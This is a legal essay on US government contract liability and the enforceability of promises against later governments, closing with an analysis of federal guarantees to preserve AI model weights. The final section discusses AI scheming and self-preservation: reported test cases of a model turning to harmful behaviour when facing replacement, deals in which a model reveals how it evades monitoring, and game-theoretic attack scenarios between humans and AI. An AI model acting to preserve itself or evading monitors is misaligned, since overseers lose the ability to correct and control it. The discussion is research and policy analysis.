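Claimants filed more than 120 goodwill cases, and Clement and colleagues counted about 45 still open when they wrote. Anchor Savings Bank, whose case was the last active one, sued in January 1995 and won $356 million in 2008. The Federal Circuit upheld the award in 2010. *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015), by the bank's lawyers at Jones Day, reports that the trial court then added $63.2 million. Block (2015), in *Anchor Savings Bank, FSB v. The United States of America*, added a further allowance, a tax gross-up, to cover the tax on the award, and the court settled it in August 2015. The government paid $513.6 million in all.

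That figure comes from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC, which administers the fund that inherited FSLIC's debts. Its accounts show $2.3 billion in appropriations for goodwill judgments and settlements through 2015. The total probably leaves out $104 million for four early settlements, which American Banker's *Treasury to Tap FSLIC Fund To Cover Goodwill Damages* reported before Congress created the special appropriation. Anchor received more than a fifth of the $2.3 billion.

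Delay reduces the real value of these awards. By statute, a claimant against the United States gets interest for the period before judgment only if a contract or an act of Congress expressly provides it. At a discount rate of five percent a year, a dollar lost in 1989 and repaid without interest in 2015 is worth about 28 cents in 1989 terms. A court can partly offset this loss by awarding profits for later years, as in *Anchor*, but a claimant who recovers only an old expense gets nothing for the delay.

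### Termination for convenience

The savings institutions' contracts at least had no termination for convenience clause. Such a clause gives the government a contractual right to cancel, so a cancellation that would otherwise be a breach does not entitle the contractor to expectation damages for the remaining work.

A court may read the termination clause into a contract that omits it. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a contract to build 2,000 housing units at Fort Polk, Louisiana, when it closed the base. The contract had no termination clause, and the builder sought more than $5 million in expected profits. The Court of Claims read the clause into the contract because procurement regulations required it. A contractor therefore can't avoid such a clause by negotiating with an official who has no power to omit it.

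Courts have set loose limits on termination for convenience. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a company all its pest-control work at certain housing while knowing of a cheaper supplier, and then used that supplier. The Court of Claims refused to treat this as a termination for convenience, and several judges would have allowed such terminations only when circumstances had changed. In 1996 the Federal Circuit held in *Krygoski Construction* that the termination-for-convenience clause does not protect the government if it acts in bad faith or abuses its discretion. The USAID contractors in *Danziger* are trying to prove that the government did so.

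For a long-term promise, a termination-for-convenience clause can matter more than the sovereign acts defense, because the government can use it without a general law and without showing that performance became impossible. If an agency promises a service for 30 years but can end the contract for convenience in the second year, the holder has little protection for the remaining 28 years beyond the costs of stopping.

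### Open-ended promises to pay

A promise to cover any loss from a future change in the law commits the government to pay an unknown amount, which raises an issue under the Anti-Deficiency Act. The Act forbids federal officials to commit more money than Congress has appropriated, or to commit money before an appropriation, unless a law authorizes it. Officials who knowingly violate it can face criminal penalties. The Act protects Congress's control over spending by preventing agencies from running up debts that Congress then has to pay.

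The Supreme Court applied it against contractors in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), four months before *Winstar*. The government had bought Agent Orange, a herbicide, for use in the Vietnam War, setting the specifications and using its wartime powers to require companies to make it. Veterans who blamed the herbicide for their health problems sued the manufacturers, who settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules, which had paid nearly $19 million of this, and a smaller manufacturer asked the government to reimburse them, arguing that it had implicitly agreed to do so.

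Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for six justices, rejected the claim. He thought it unlikely that a contracting officer had agreed to an unlimited indemnity that the Anti-Deficiency Act would normally forbid. Congress had also set up procedures for indemnifying some defense contractors, which would have been unnecessary if officials could make such promises implicitly. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, thought the companies should have a chance to prove their case, because the government had compelled them to produce the chemical.

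*Hercules* makes it harder to rely on a risk-shifting promise, because the wider a promise of compensation is, the more it resembles an open-ended indemnity. In *Winstar*, a statute let FSLIC guarantee buyers against loss, but most agencies have no such authority. A promise to pay up to a fixed amount, backed by an appropriation, is safer than a promise to pay whatever the loss turns out to be.

The Act is less of an obstacle to recovery once an agency has made a contract within its appropriation. In *Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012), Congress had appropriated enough to pay any one tribal contractor in full but not all of them together. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay each in full, because a contractor cannot be expected to track how an agency divides a lump sum.

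### Where the money comes from

A judgment against the United States does not let the winner seize government property. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation, so the winner depends on Congress for payment. For most claims, Congress has already provided the money through the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation created in 1956 that pays court judgments and settlements that no other law funds. At first it covered only judgments of up to $100,000, but Congress removed that limit in 1977.

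In the goodwill cases, the phrase about other sources affected where the money came from. According to the FDIC's accounts, Department of Justice lawyers concluded in 1998 that the fund holding FSLIC's old debts was available to pay the judgments. In an appropriations act for 2000, Congress let that fund draw whatever it needed from the Treasury. Congress thus paid for its breach through a separate account, without taking money from any agency that still regulated savings institutions.

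Congress has rarely refused to pay judgments against the government. Justice John Marshall Harlan II noted in *Glidden Co. v. Zdanok* (1962) that a 1933 study had found only 15 refusals in 70 years. The Judgment Fund has since made refusal harder, because payments no longer need separate approval from Congress, which must now act to stop one. But Congress can still pass ordinary legislation to repeal the fund, limit it or exclude a class of claims.

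Congress can also stop a claim before it reaches judgment by withdrawing consent to suit, which *Lynch* treated as separate from the contract right. *Perry v. United States* (1935) illustrates both this limit and the need to prove a loss. Perry held a $10,000 government bond from the First World War that was payable in gold. By 1934 the government had reduced the gold content of the dollar, and he claimed $16,931.25 in the new currency. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not cancel the promise, but it awarded him nothing. The government had lawfully restricted the ownership and export of gold, so Perry could not have sold the coins freely, and he had not shown that payment in paper currency left him worse off. Six months later Congress withdrew its consent to suits of this kind, except those filed in the next few months.

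*Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020) is the best modern example of the opposite result. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a three-year program to encourage insurers to sell policies on new exchanges. Insurers with large gains paid into the program, and under the statute the government "shall pay" those with large losses. The losses exceeded the gains by more than $12 billion. Congress had appropriated no money for the difference, and from December 2014 its spending bills barred the responsible agency from using the agency's main sources of funds to cover it.

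The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the insurers. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion held that the statute obligated the government to pay even without an appropriation. The spending bills cut off particular sources of money but did not clearly repeal that obligation, and the insurers could sue for payment under the Tucker Act. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the statute said nothing about a right to sue and that the Court was bailing out insurers for a risk they had chosen to take.

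The insurers won under the statute, and the Court did not decide whether they also had an implied contract. Their position was strong because they had sold the policies before Congress cut off the money. The case offers less protection for future years, since Congress can repeal a statutory duty before anyone earns payment under it. Gordon argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that many such statutes should be treated as contracts. Most tax credits and farm subsidies, and even Medicare, promise payment to whoever performs a stated act, and contract law would offer better remedies if a later government broke the promise.

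### Agreements that courts will not hear

Some promises can't be enforced even when they are clear, the official who made them had authority and money is available. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of William Lloyd claimed that President Lincoln had hired him in July 1861 to spy in the South for $200 a month. Lloyd had received only his expenses. The Court of Claims found that he had done the work, but the Supreme Court refused to allow the suit. It reasoned that both sides must have understood that the agreement would stay secret, and that a lawsuit would reveal that it existed.

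In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a married couple said they had spied for the Central Intelligence Agency during the Cold War in return for a promise of lifelong support. The agency resettled them in the United States and paid them until the husband's salary made payments unnecessary. He lost his job in 1997, and the agency declined to resume the payments. The couple tried to avoid the *Totten* rule by claiming a violation of due process instead of a breach of contract. A unanimous Supreme Court held that the rule bars any suit whose success depends on proving a secret espionage relationship.

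The rule protects active agents, who could be exposed if former agents sued. It also leaves the agency to decide alone whether it kept its promise. An openly acknowledged contract doesn't fall under *Totten*, but secrecy can still limit the remedy. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the contractors could not prove their defense without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they were when the suit began, so neither recovered money on the claims that depended on those secrets.

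### Terminated grants

The central question in the grant disputes since 2025 is whether money is an adequate substitute for performance, although the courts have mostly discussed jurisdiction. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), eight states wanted teacher-training grants restored. Five justices paused a lower court's order in the states' favor. They reasoned that the government was unlikely to get the money back once it had paid, while the states, which had said they could keep the programs going, could seek the money later in the Court of Federal Claims.

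The August decision, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, concerned roughly $783 million in research grants. Four justices would have let the district court decide the whole dispute, and four would have sent it all to another court. Justice Barrett's vote split the dispute between the two courts.

A recipient can therefore win a ruling that the policy behind a cancellation was unlawful and still need a second case to get paid. It can't easily pursue both cases at once, because another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit on substantially the same facts is pending elsewhere. In the western states, free-speech claims can still go to a district court after *Thakur*.

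The second case may also fail at the start, because some judges have doubted that a grant is a contract if the government receives nothing in return. In a 2017 dispute over clearing waterways in Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina, a Court of Federal Claims judge dismissed a parish's claim partly for this reason, and the Federal Circuit affirmed in 2019 on another ground. If the Court of Federal Claims took that view of ordinary grants, both courts might refuse the same case, since a district court could treat the grant as a contract and the Court of Federal Claims could disagree.

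Even a grant recipient who wins there may recover little, because a grant usually reimburses costs and includes no profit, which leaves little to claim as expectation damages. If a laboratory has dismissed its staff and lost the patients in a clinical trial, a payment for closing costs will not restart the research. Federal grant rules also let an agency cancel an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms say so. In August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to put termination for convenience clauses into discretionary grants, which will further weaken later claims.

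### Whether damages make promises credible

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether the government should pay ordinary damages. One argument for paying them is that the government needs others to be willing to contract with it. The plurality in *Winstar* (Supreme Court 1996) described the government's practical capacity to make contracts as "of the essence of sovereignty", quoting a 1938 decision. A government that can't bind itself has to pay more up front, or offer security, to get the same bargain. Totman and Stuart Nibley also argue that judges overprotect the government when it acts as a contractor, and that it has good reason to give up its sovereign privileges in that role.

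Ordinary damages are supposed to make a party weigh its partner's losses before it breaks a promise. But in *Governmental Liability for Breach of Contract*, Fischel and Sykes argue that governments differ from private firms in ways that can justify many of the special rules on government contracts, and they regard *Winstar* as an economic mistake. Fischel also testified for the government in *California Federal*, which does not refute the argument but is a reason to look for independent support.

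Wickelgren (2001), in *Damages for Breach of Contract*, argues that a government that expects to lose office can write a contract that its successor will find hard to renegotiate. In his model, the usual measures of damages make this problem worse. The more a successor must pay to leave a contract, the more an outgoing government can use one to entrench a policy. *Purchasing the Right to Govern* makes a related complaint about *Winstar*, which it treats as creating a presumption that the government pays when it changes a regulatory policy reflected in an agreement.

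Gillian Hadfield's *Of Sovereignty and Contract* (1999) favors a smaller remedy, in which a government that breaks a contract by changing its policy repays its partner's reliance losses but not expected profits. The partner would then be no worse off for having trusted the government, and later voters would not have to pay the full value of an earlier government's bargain to get out of it. The weakness is that a partner who can at best break even after a breach will ask for a higher return at the start.

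The goodwill litigation offers evidence on both sides of whether damages deter Congress from breaking promises. Congress broke the agreements although members had warned that they might be binding, and the government paid years later, from a fund that put no pressure on the officials responsible. The prospect of late and uncertain damages seems to have done little to deter Congress. But in 1989 Congress could still hope that the government would pay nothing, because no court had yet held that such agreements shifted the risk of a new law to the government. A Congress that breaks similar promises today knows that the government may have to pay. Whether this restrains Congress will depend on how large the payment is and how soon it is due, and for most holders the rules on proof, interest and termination keep it small and distant.

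## Whether a US government guarantee to an AI system could bind later governments

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making deals with AI systems whose goals may conflict with their developers'. A developer would offer such a system money or continued existence in return for honesty and useful work. The system might have to wait decades for its reward, and by then different people would be running the company and the government.

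### Why researchers propose deals with AI systems

These proposals address the risk of scheming, in which an AI system pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on systems with at most about a one percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system can expect its developer to replace it with a more capable one that may not share its goals, so it may gain more from a deal than from sabotage. It could demonstrate how it evades monitoring, report security flaws or stop undermining safety research. The developer would then learn of the danger before building a more powerful system.

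Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggests paying for this help through a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests. A neutral party would hold most of the money in escrow until people have better tools for checking whether the system kept its side of the deal. The main obstacle is that the system may not believe it will get the money. A larger offer can make up for some of that doubt, but an implausibly large one adds to it.

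*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that a promise not to delete an AI system is especially hard to believe. In the paper's model, people and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the model doesn't assume that AI systems are conscious, just that their behavior responds to incentives.

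A legal right not to be deleted would move some value from people to the AI system. If people still made the system work for them, but the right left it with 1,500 and them with 3,500, the system would do better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000. This peace is fragile. If an attack by one side alone were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the system from attacking. They would keep at most 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving an obedient system alone, so no version of the right would work.

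Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to doubt that people will keep honoring the right, because honoring it is a continuing burden. The doubt grows if the systems are becoming more powerful, since people then have a reason to attack while they still can. A later law ordering the destruction of large models would be an example of what the systems feared.

### Why a company's promise may not be enough

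Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has already made a promise of this kind. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anthropic gave safety as one reason, because in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 had resorted to harmful behavior when it faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company also interviews models about their preferences when it retires them, but doesn't commit to act on the answers. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

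This pledge would be hard to enforce. Anthropic asked for nothing in return, so a court would probably not treat it as a contract. The pledge also gives no protection against a change in the law. If Congress ordered Anthropic to destroy the weights, the company would have the same excuse as the grain dealer after an export ban. A company could agree to pay if that happened, but it may not exist in 50 years. The federal government is the natural party to take on the risk because, unlike a company, it controls the law, and it will probably last longer.

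As of December 2026, the US government appears to have made no public guarantee to an AI system. The closest equivalents are its agreements with developers, which have not been very stable. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's policies. Unlike those companies, a model in storage could not take part in a renegotiation.

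Control of Congress also changes. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. A 50-year guarantee would have to last through 25 Congresses. Governments may also refuse to give one. Stephen Fowler, commenting on a proposal for such deals, suspected that any major government would find them unpalatable, and worried that AI systems could manipulate people through their sense of obligation.

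### Who would hold the promise

Salib and Goldstein explain that under current law an AI system has no rights and belongs to whoever created it. It therefore can't make a contract or sue, so people would have to do both for it.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025), on which Fowler commented, describes an arrangement that needs no new law. The developer makes contracts with several people whom the AI system trusts. Each person agrees to recommend publicly that the system work for the developer, and the developer agrees to pay that person if the system behaves as promised. Each person also promises the system, separately, that they will spend the money as the system wishes. Courts could enforce the developer's promise to pay, but the system would have to rely on the honesty of the people it had chosen. A trust with several trustees reduces the risk of dishonesty,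 because no single person controls the money and trustees have legal duties. But Redwood Research warns that the law was not designed for trustees who represent an AI system.

A trust should pay for its guarantee, as recommended in Nardo's scheme, because a court normally enforces a promise only if the other side gave something for it. Payment also helped to distinguish the veterans in *Lynch* from California in *Bowen*.

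Mikhail Samin, another commenter, pointed out that an AI system can't easily tell whether a developer really signed a contract or faked the evidence. A public statute would help because news reports, court filings and legal databases would all mention it, and a developer would struggle to forge them all consistently.

Congress could instead give AI systems rights of their own. Salib and Goldstein would let them make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system have inalienable ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs, but leaves open which systems would qualify and how the law should count copies. Such ownership would restrict developers, but Congress could repeal an ordinary statute that created it, even one that called the right inalienable. The Fifth Amendment might then require compensation, so the system would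 again have at most a claim to money.

### A promise to keep a model for 50 years

Suppose in 2027 a federal agency makes a contract with a private trust set up for one AI model. The developer has given the agency a copy of the weights. The agency promises to keep the copy for 50 years and to pay the trust $50 million if the government deletes it for any reason, including a change in the law. In return, the trust pays $2 million toward storage, and the model shows the agency how it could evade monitoring. In 2035 Congress orders everyone in the United States to destroy all models above a certain size. The agency deletes its copy and refuses to pay, and the trust sues.

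The trust must first show that the agency had authority to make both promises. An agency with a program for studying AI models can probably contract to store one. Its authority to promise the payment is more doubtful, because the payment could fall due at any time until 2077 and most appropriations last for only one or a few years. Although the guarantee is for a fixed sum, unlike the unlimited indemnity in *Hercules*, the agency would still have violated the Anti-Deficiency Act if no appropriation covered the $50 million and no statute authorized the commitment. The trust's lawyers should therefore ask for a statute that authorizes such guarantees and provides money that remains available for the whole period. The statute should also rule out termination for convenience.

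If the agency had authority, the result would depend on the remedy the trust sought. A court order to keep the weights would exempt the model from the 2035 statute, so the trust would need unmistakable words in the contract. The promise of 50 years' storage is clear, but like California's exit clause, it does not address Congress's power to change the law. Even a clause stating that no later statute will apply to the model might not be enough, because the government would argue that no government can contract away the power to destroy something dangerous. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument for states and left it open for the federal government. The trust would also need a court that can issue such an order, which the Court of Federal Claims generally cannot.

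The $50 million promise is risk-shifting and has a much better chance of being enforced. Paying it would leave the 2035 statute in force and the model destroyed, so under Souter's approach in *Winstar* the trust would not need unmistakable words. The clause probably has them anyway. Unlike the savings institutions' contracts, it mentions a change in the law, so it should satisfy Scalia and perhaps even Rehnquist. The payment would not bring the model back, which makes it a poor remedy for the AI system but also means that Rehnquist's objection, that damages can have the same effect as an injunction, does not apply.

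The government would then argue that the 2035 statute was a public and general act, and it would probably be right, because the statute applies to companies, universities and private owners as well as to federal agencies. The answer might change if most of the country's large models were in federal storage under similar contracts, since the statute would then have a substantial effect on the government's own obligations. But even a public and general act excuses the government only from obligations that the act prevents it from performing. The statute made it illegal to keep the weights, but the government could still legally pay the $50 million, and the contract put the risk of such a law on the government. The trust should make this argument from the start, because the builder in *Conner Bros.* lost a similar one by raising it too late.

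The agency might also argue that the $50 million is a penalty. Courts enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, but not if its purpose is to punish a breach. A record of how the parties chose the figure would help the trust. It would be safer to word the payment like an insurance payout, as something the trust bought for its $2 million. Then deleting the weights under a new law would not be a breach. Only refusing to pay would be, and the agency could hardly argue that the 2035 statute had stopped it from paying.

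Even if the trust won, the award might be worth less than it appears. Awards usually don't include interest for the period before judgment, and inflation would reduce the sum's value for up to 50 years. If prices rose by two percent a year, $50 million in 2077 would buy about what $18.6 million buys in 2027. Indexing the sum to inflation would fix this, but the agency would then need authority for an amount it couldn't state in advance.

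### Four changes to the case

**No payment clause.** Without the promise of $50 million, the trust has to argue that the government took on the risk of a new law when it agreed to store the weights. Souter might have accepted this, since the agency could have foreseen a change in AI law by 2026 and asked for a clause excusing it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill allowing the government to block unsafe models. But the agency could answer that it had promised storage, not favorable regulation, so the contract is weaker evidence of a guarantee than the goodwill agreements were.

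Even if the trust won that argument, it would struggle to prove a loss. The trust earned nothing from the weights, so it has no lost profits, and it couldn't sell a model that belonged to the developer. Training a new model would cost a great deal but would not reproduce the old one, and the 2035 statute would forbid it if the model was large enough. The model valued its own survival, but it is not a party to the contract and has no losses that a court would recognize. The simplest remedy would be to return the storage payment. If the court deducted eight years of storage from the $2 million, the trust would get $1.68 million. The trust might also claim the value of what the model revealed about its monitors, but the government would reply that the developer owned the model and could have asked it for the same information for free. A fixed sum avoids these disputes, so the payment clause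 matters more here than in an ordinary commercial contract.

**A statute aimed only at this program.** Suppose instead that Congress orders the agency to delete the models it holds under these guarantees and pay nothing for them, while letting private owners keep models of the same size. As in *Centex*, the law would target the government's own contracts, so neither defense should succeed. Cancelling the payment just to save money would also resemble the repeal of the veterans' insurance in *Lynch*. The trust's claim to $50 million is therefore stronger than under the general law, but the weights are no safer. Congress can still order a federal agency to delete models it holds, and a court will normally award money for the broken promise. Congress could also withdraw its consent to the trust's suit.

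The president might order the deletion by emergency executive order after a security incident. The law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that the government used its export-control powers to take a single model offline in the summer of 2026 and then negotiated its return. Whether a deletion order would be public and general would depend on its reasons and on whom else it affected. An order to delete every copy of the model, including the developer's, would look like the closure of the Rangers' compound in *Conner Bros.* An order covering only the agency's copy would look more like the refused drilling permit in *Sun Oil*. The payment clause should work in both situations because it covers deletion for any reason.

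The trust could challenge an executive order in a way that it could not challenge a statute. The president needs legal authority for the order, so the trust could ask a district court to block it as unlawful. The trust would have to base its claim on the limits of the president's powers, because a judge who thought that the trust was really enforcing its contract would probably send the case to the Court of Federal Claims. It would also have to act before the agency deleted the files, and deletion might take only minutes. A contract should therefore require notice, perhaps 30 days, before any deletion. An emergency order might override the notice requirement too, but if the agency simply failed to give notice, the trust could argue, like the contractor on the missile range, that the agency had broken a duty of its own.

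Some agreements would be classified because they revealed weaknesses in military or intelligence systems. Secrecy about AI policy was already common in 2026. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* notes that the full text of the Department of War's classified agreements with Google and OpenAI is not public. The Trump administration had not released its framework for AI models as of October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). If the agreement was a secret arrangement for spying, the *Totten* rule would probably bar the suit. If the government had acknowledged the contract but kept its details secret, the trust could sue, but it might lose because it couldn't use the evidence it needed.

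The parties could reduce this problem by signing a public contract that contains the payment clause and a classified one that describes the model's work. Payment should depend on a fact that the trust can prove in open court, such as whether the agency can still produce a file that matches an agreed digital fingerprint. If payment depended on how well the model had performed a secret task, the trust would still need the classified evidence.

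### What the guarantee is worth to the AI system

An AI system deciding whether to accept the guarantee would have to consider the chance *p* that the weights survive for 50 years and the chance *q* that the trust collects if they are deleted. If the system values survival at *K* and the payment at *M*, the guarantee's expected value is *pK* + (1 − *p*)*qM*.

These numbers are invented. Survival is worth 100 to the system, and a bare promise of storage gives the weights a 40 percent chance of surviving. If the government deletes them, the trust has a 70 percent chance of collecting. The table compares a system that values the $50 million at 10 with one that values it at 80, perhaps because the second cares about a charity the trust could support.

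| Terms of the guarantee | Value if the money is worth 10 | Value if the money is worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage with no payment clause | 40 | 40 |
| A payment clause that has no effect on the chance of survival | 44.2 | 73.6 |
| A payment clause that raises the chance of survival to 50 percent | 53.5 | 78 |

The system should compare these figures with what it could expect without a deal. Nardo makes the same comparison, measuring a system's incentive to comply by the difference between its best compliant and non-compliant options. Suppose keeping quiet is worth 45. Keeping quiet can be worth more than a bare promise of storage, because the developer may keep the weights anyway, and admitting to scheming gives people a reason to delete the system.

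The system that cares about money should accept either version of the payment clause. The one that cares mainly about survival should accept only if the clause makes deletion less likely. In the last row, one more percentage point on the chance of survival is worth 0.93 to that system, while one more point on the chance of payment is worth 0.05. For the other system the two are nearly equal, at 0.44 and 0.40. Negotiators would need to know what an AI system wants to tell whether a legally sound payment clause would persuade it. They would also need to know whether it wants to run again, because stored weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers, and the agency in the example never promised to do that.

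### Whether liability makes up for an irreversible loss

The obvious objection to the guarantee is that no payment to a trust can leave a deleted model as well off as if the government had kept its promise. An owner of rural housing who wins damages can buy another building, but money cannot restore deleted weights. The trust can only spend the money on something else the model cared about, if there was anything.

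The reply is that liability can protect the weights by making it expensive to delete them. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with an ordinary sale. The buyer and the seller each gain 3 if the buyer pays, but a buyer who takes the goods without paying gains 5. If a court makes that buyer pay damages and legal costs, the gain falls to 2, so paying for the goods becomes the better choice. The seller may never need to sue, because the buyer knows what would happen.

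This works because the court takes away more than the buyer gained by cheating. But if the 2035 Congress believed that large models could cause a disaster costing billions of dollars, it would gladly pay $50 million to be rid of one. Salib and Goldstein see a similar limit for a general peace agreement between people and AI systems, which they think no court could enforce because a breach might leave nobody to sue. The trust would survive the model and could sue, but its claim is too small to stop a government that fears a disaster.

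Liability would be more effective at preventing deletions that result from neglect or a wish to save small sums. Anthropic describes keeping weights as a low-cost step, so an agency would save little by deleting them, but a new director might still close an archive that nobody used. Owing $50 million in damages would make that hard to justify. Liability could also affect the details of a general law, since officials drafting the 2035 statute would have a reason to ask whether an encrypted copy in a vault is as dangerous as a running model, and the trustees would have a reason to press for an exception. That influence would weaken if the damages came from the Judgment Fund and cost the agency nothing.

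A larger sum would deter Congress more, and $50 billion might make it think carefully before ordering the deletion. But an agency would find it much harder to get authority for such a promise, a court would be more likely to call the sum a penalty, and Congress would have a stronger motive to withdraw its consent to suit. The sum would also deter Congress from deleting a system that was really dangerous. Officials in 2027 can't know what a model will be able to do on the computers of 2060, and they should not make it ruinous for later voters to protect themselves. A moderate sum is therefore easier to defend, although it gives a system that cares only about survival little reason to accept.

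### Three other ways to make the promise

The government could pay money in advance to a private trust. The trust would not need to sue, and the payment would be a completed act like the land grants in *Fletcher v. Peck*, which a later legislature could not simply undo. The payment could be modest if the trust can wait. At a return of three percent a year above inflation, $11.4 million invested in 2027 would grow to $50 million in 2027 prices by 2077. Federal law generally forbids payment in advance unless Congress authorizes it, so this form also needs a statute. Its main weakness is that a government that has already paid loses nothing more by deleting the weights. To correct this, the government could deposit the full $50 million in escrow with an independent bank, which would release it to the trust after a deletion or return it to the Treasury after 50 years of storage. Congress could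 still try to take the deposit back, but it would have to seize money from a private bank and defend the seizure under the Fifth Amendment.

A contract with a US state would have the protection of the Contract Clause, which Congress's promises lack. The clause would be most useful for protecting the promise of payment. In *United States Trust* the Supreme Court struck down a state's repeal of a financial promise to bondholders, but a state could probably use its police power to break a promise to preserve a dangerous model. The trust would also need the state's consent to sue it for money. A valid federal law ordering the destruction of large models would override the state's promise to keep one, and the draft Senate bill that Stan describes would override state AI laws more generally. A state could agree to pay even if Congress caused the deletion, and the trust might then collect. That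 would do little to protect the weights, because the state would bear the cost and Congress would have no financial reason to avoid causing the deletion.

A treaty would make the promise to another country. The United States and an ally could each agree to keep a copy of the model, and the ally could protest or retaliate if the United States deleted its copy. The trust would not be a party and could probably not enforce the treaty in an American court. The treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a later statute would override it under US law. The 2035 law would therefore destroy the American copy, as it would under the contract. The ally's copy might survive, because Congress can't order a foreign government to delete a file. An AI system that values survival far more than money might value that second copy more than any payment clause. The second copy would also be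 the hardest term to obtain, because a government that fears a model is unlikely to send a copy of it abroad.
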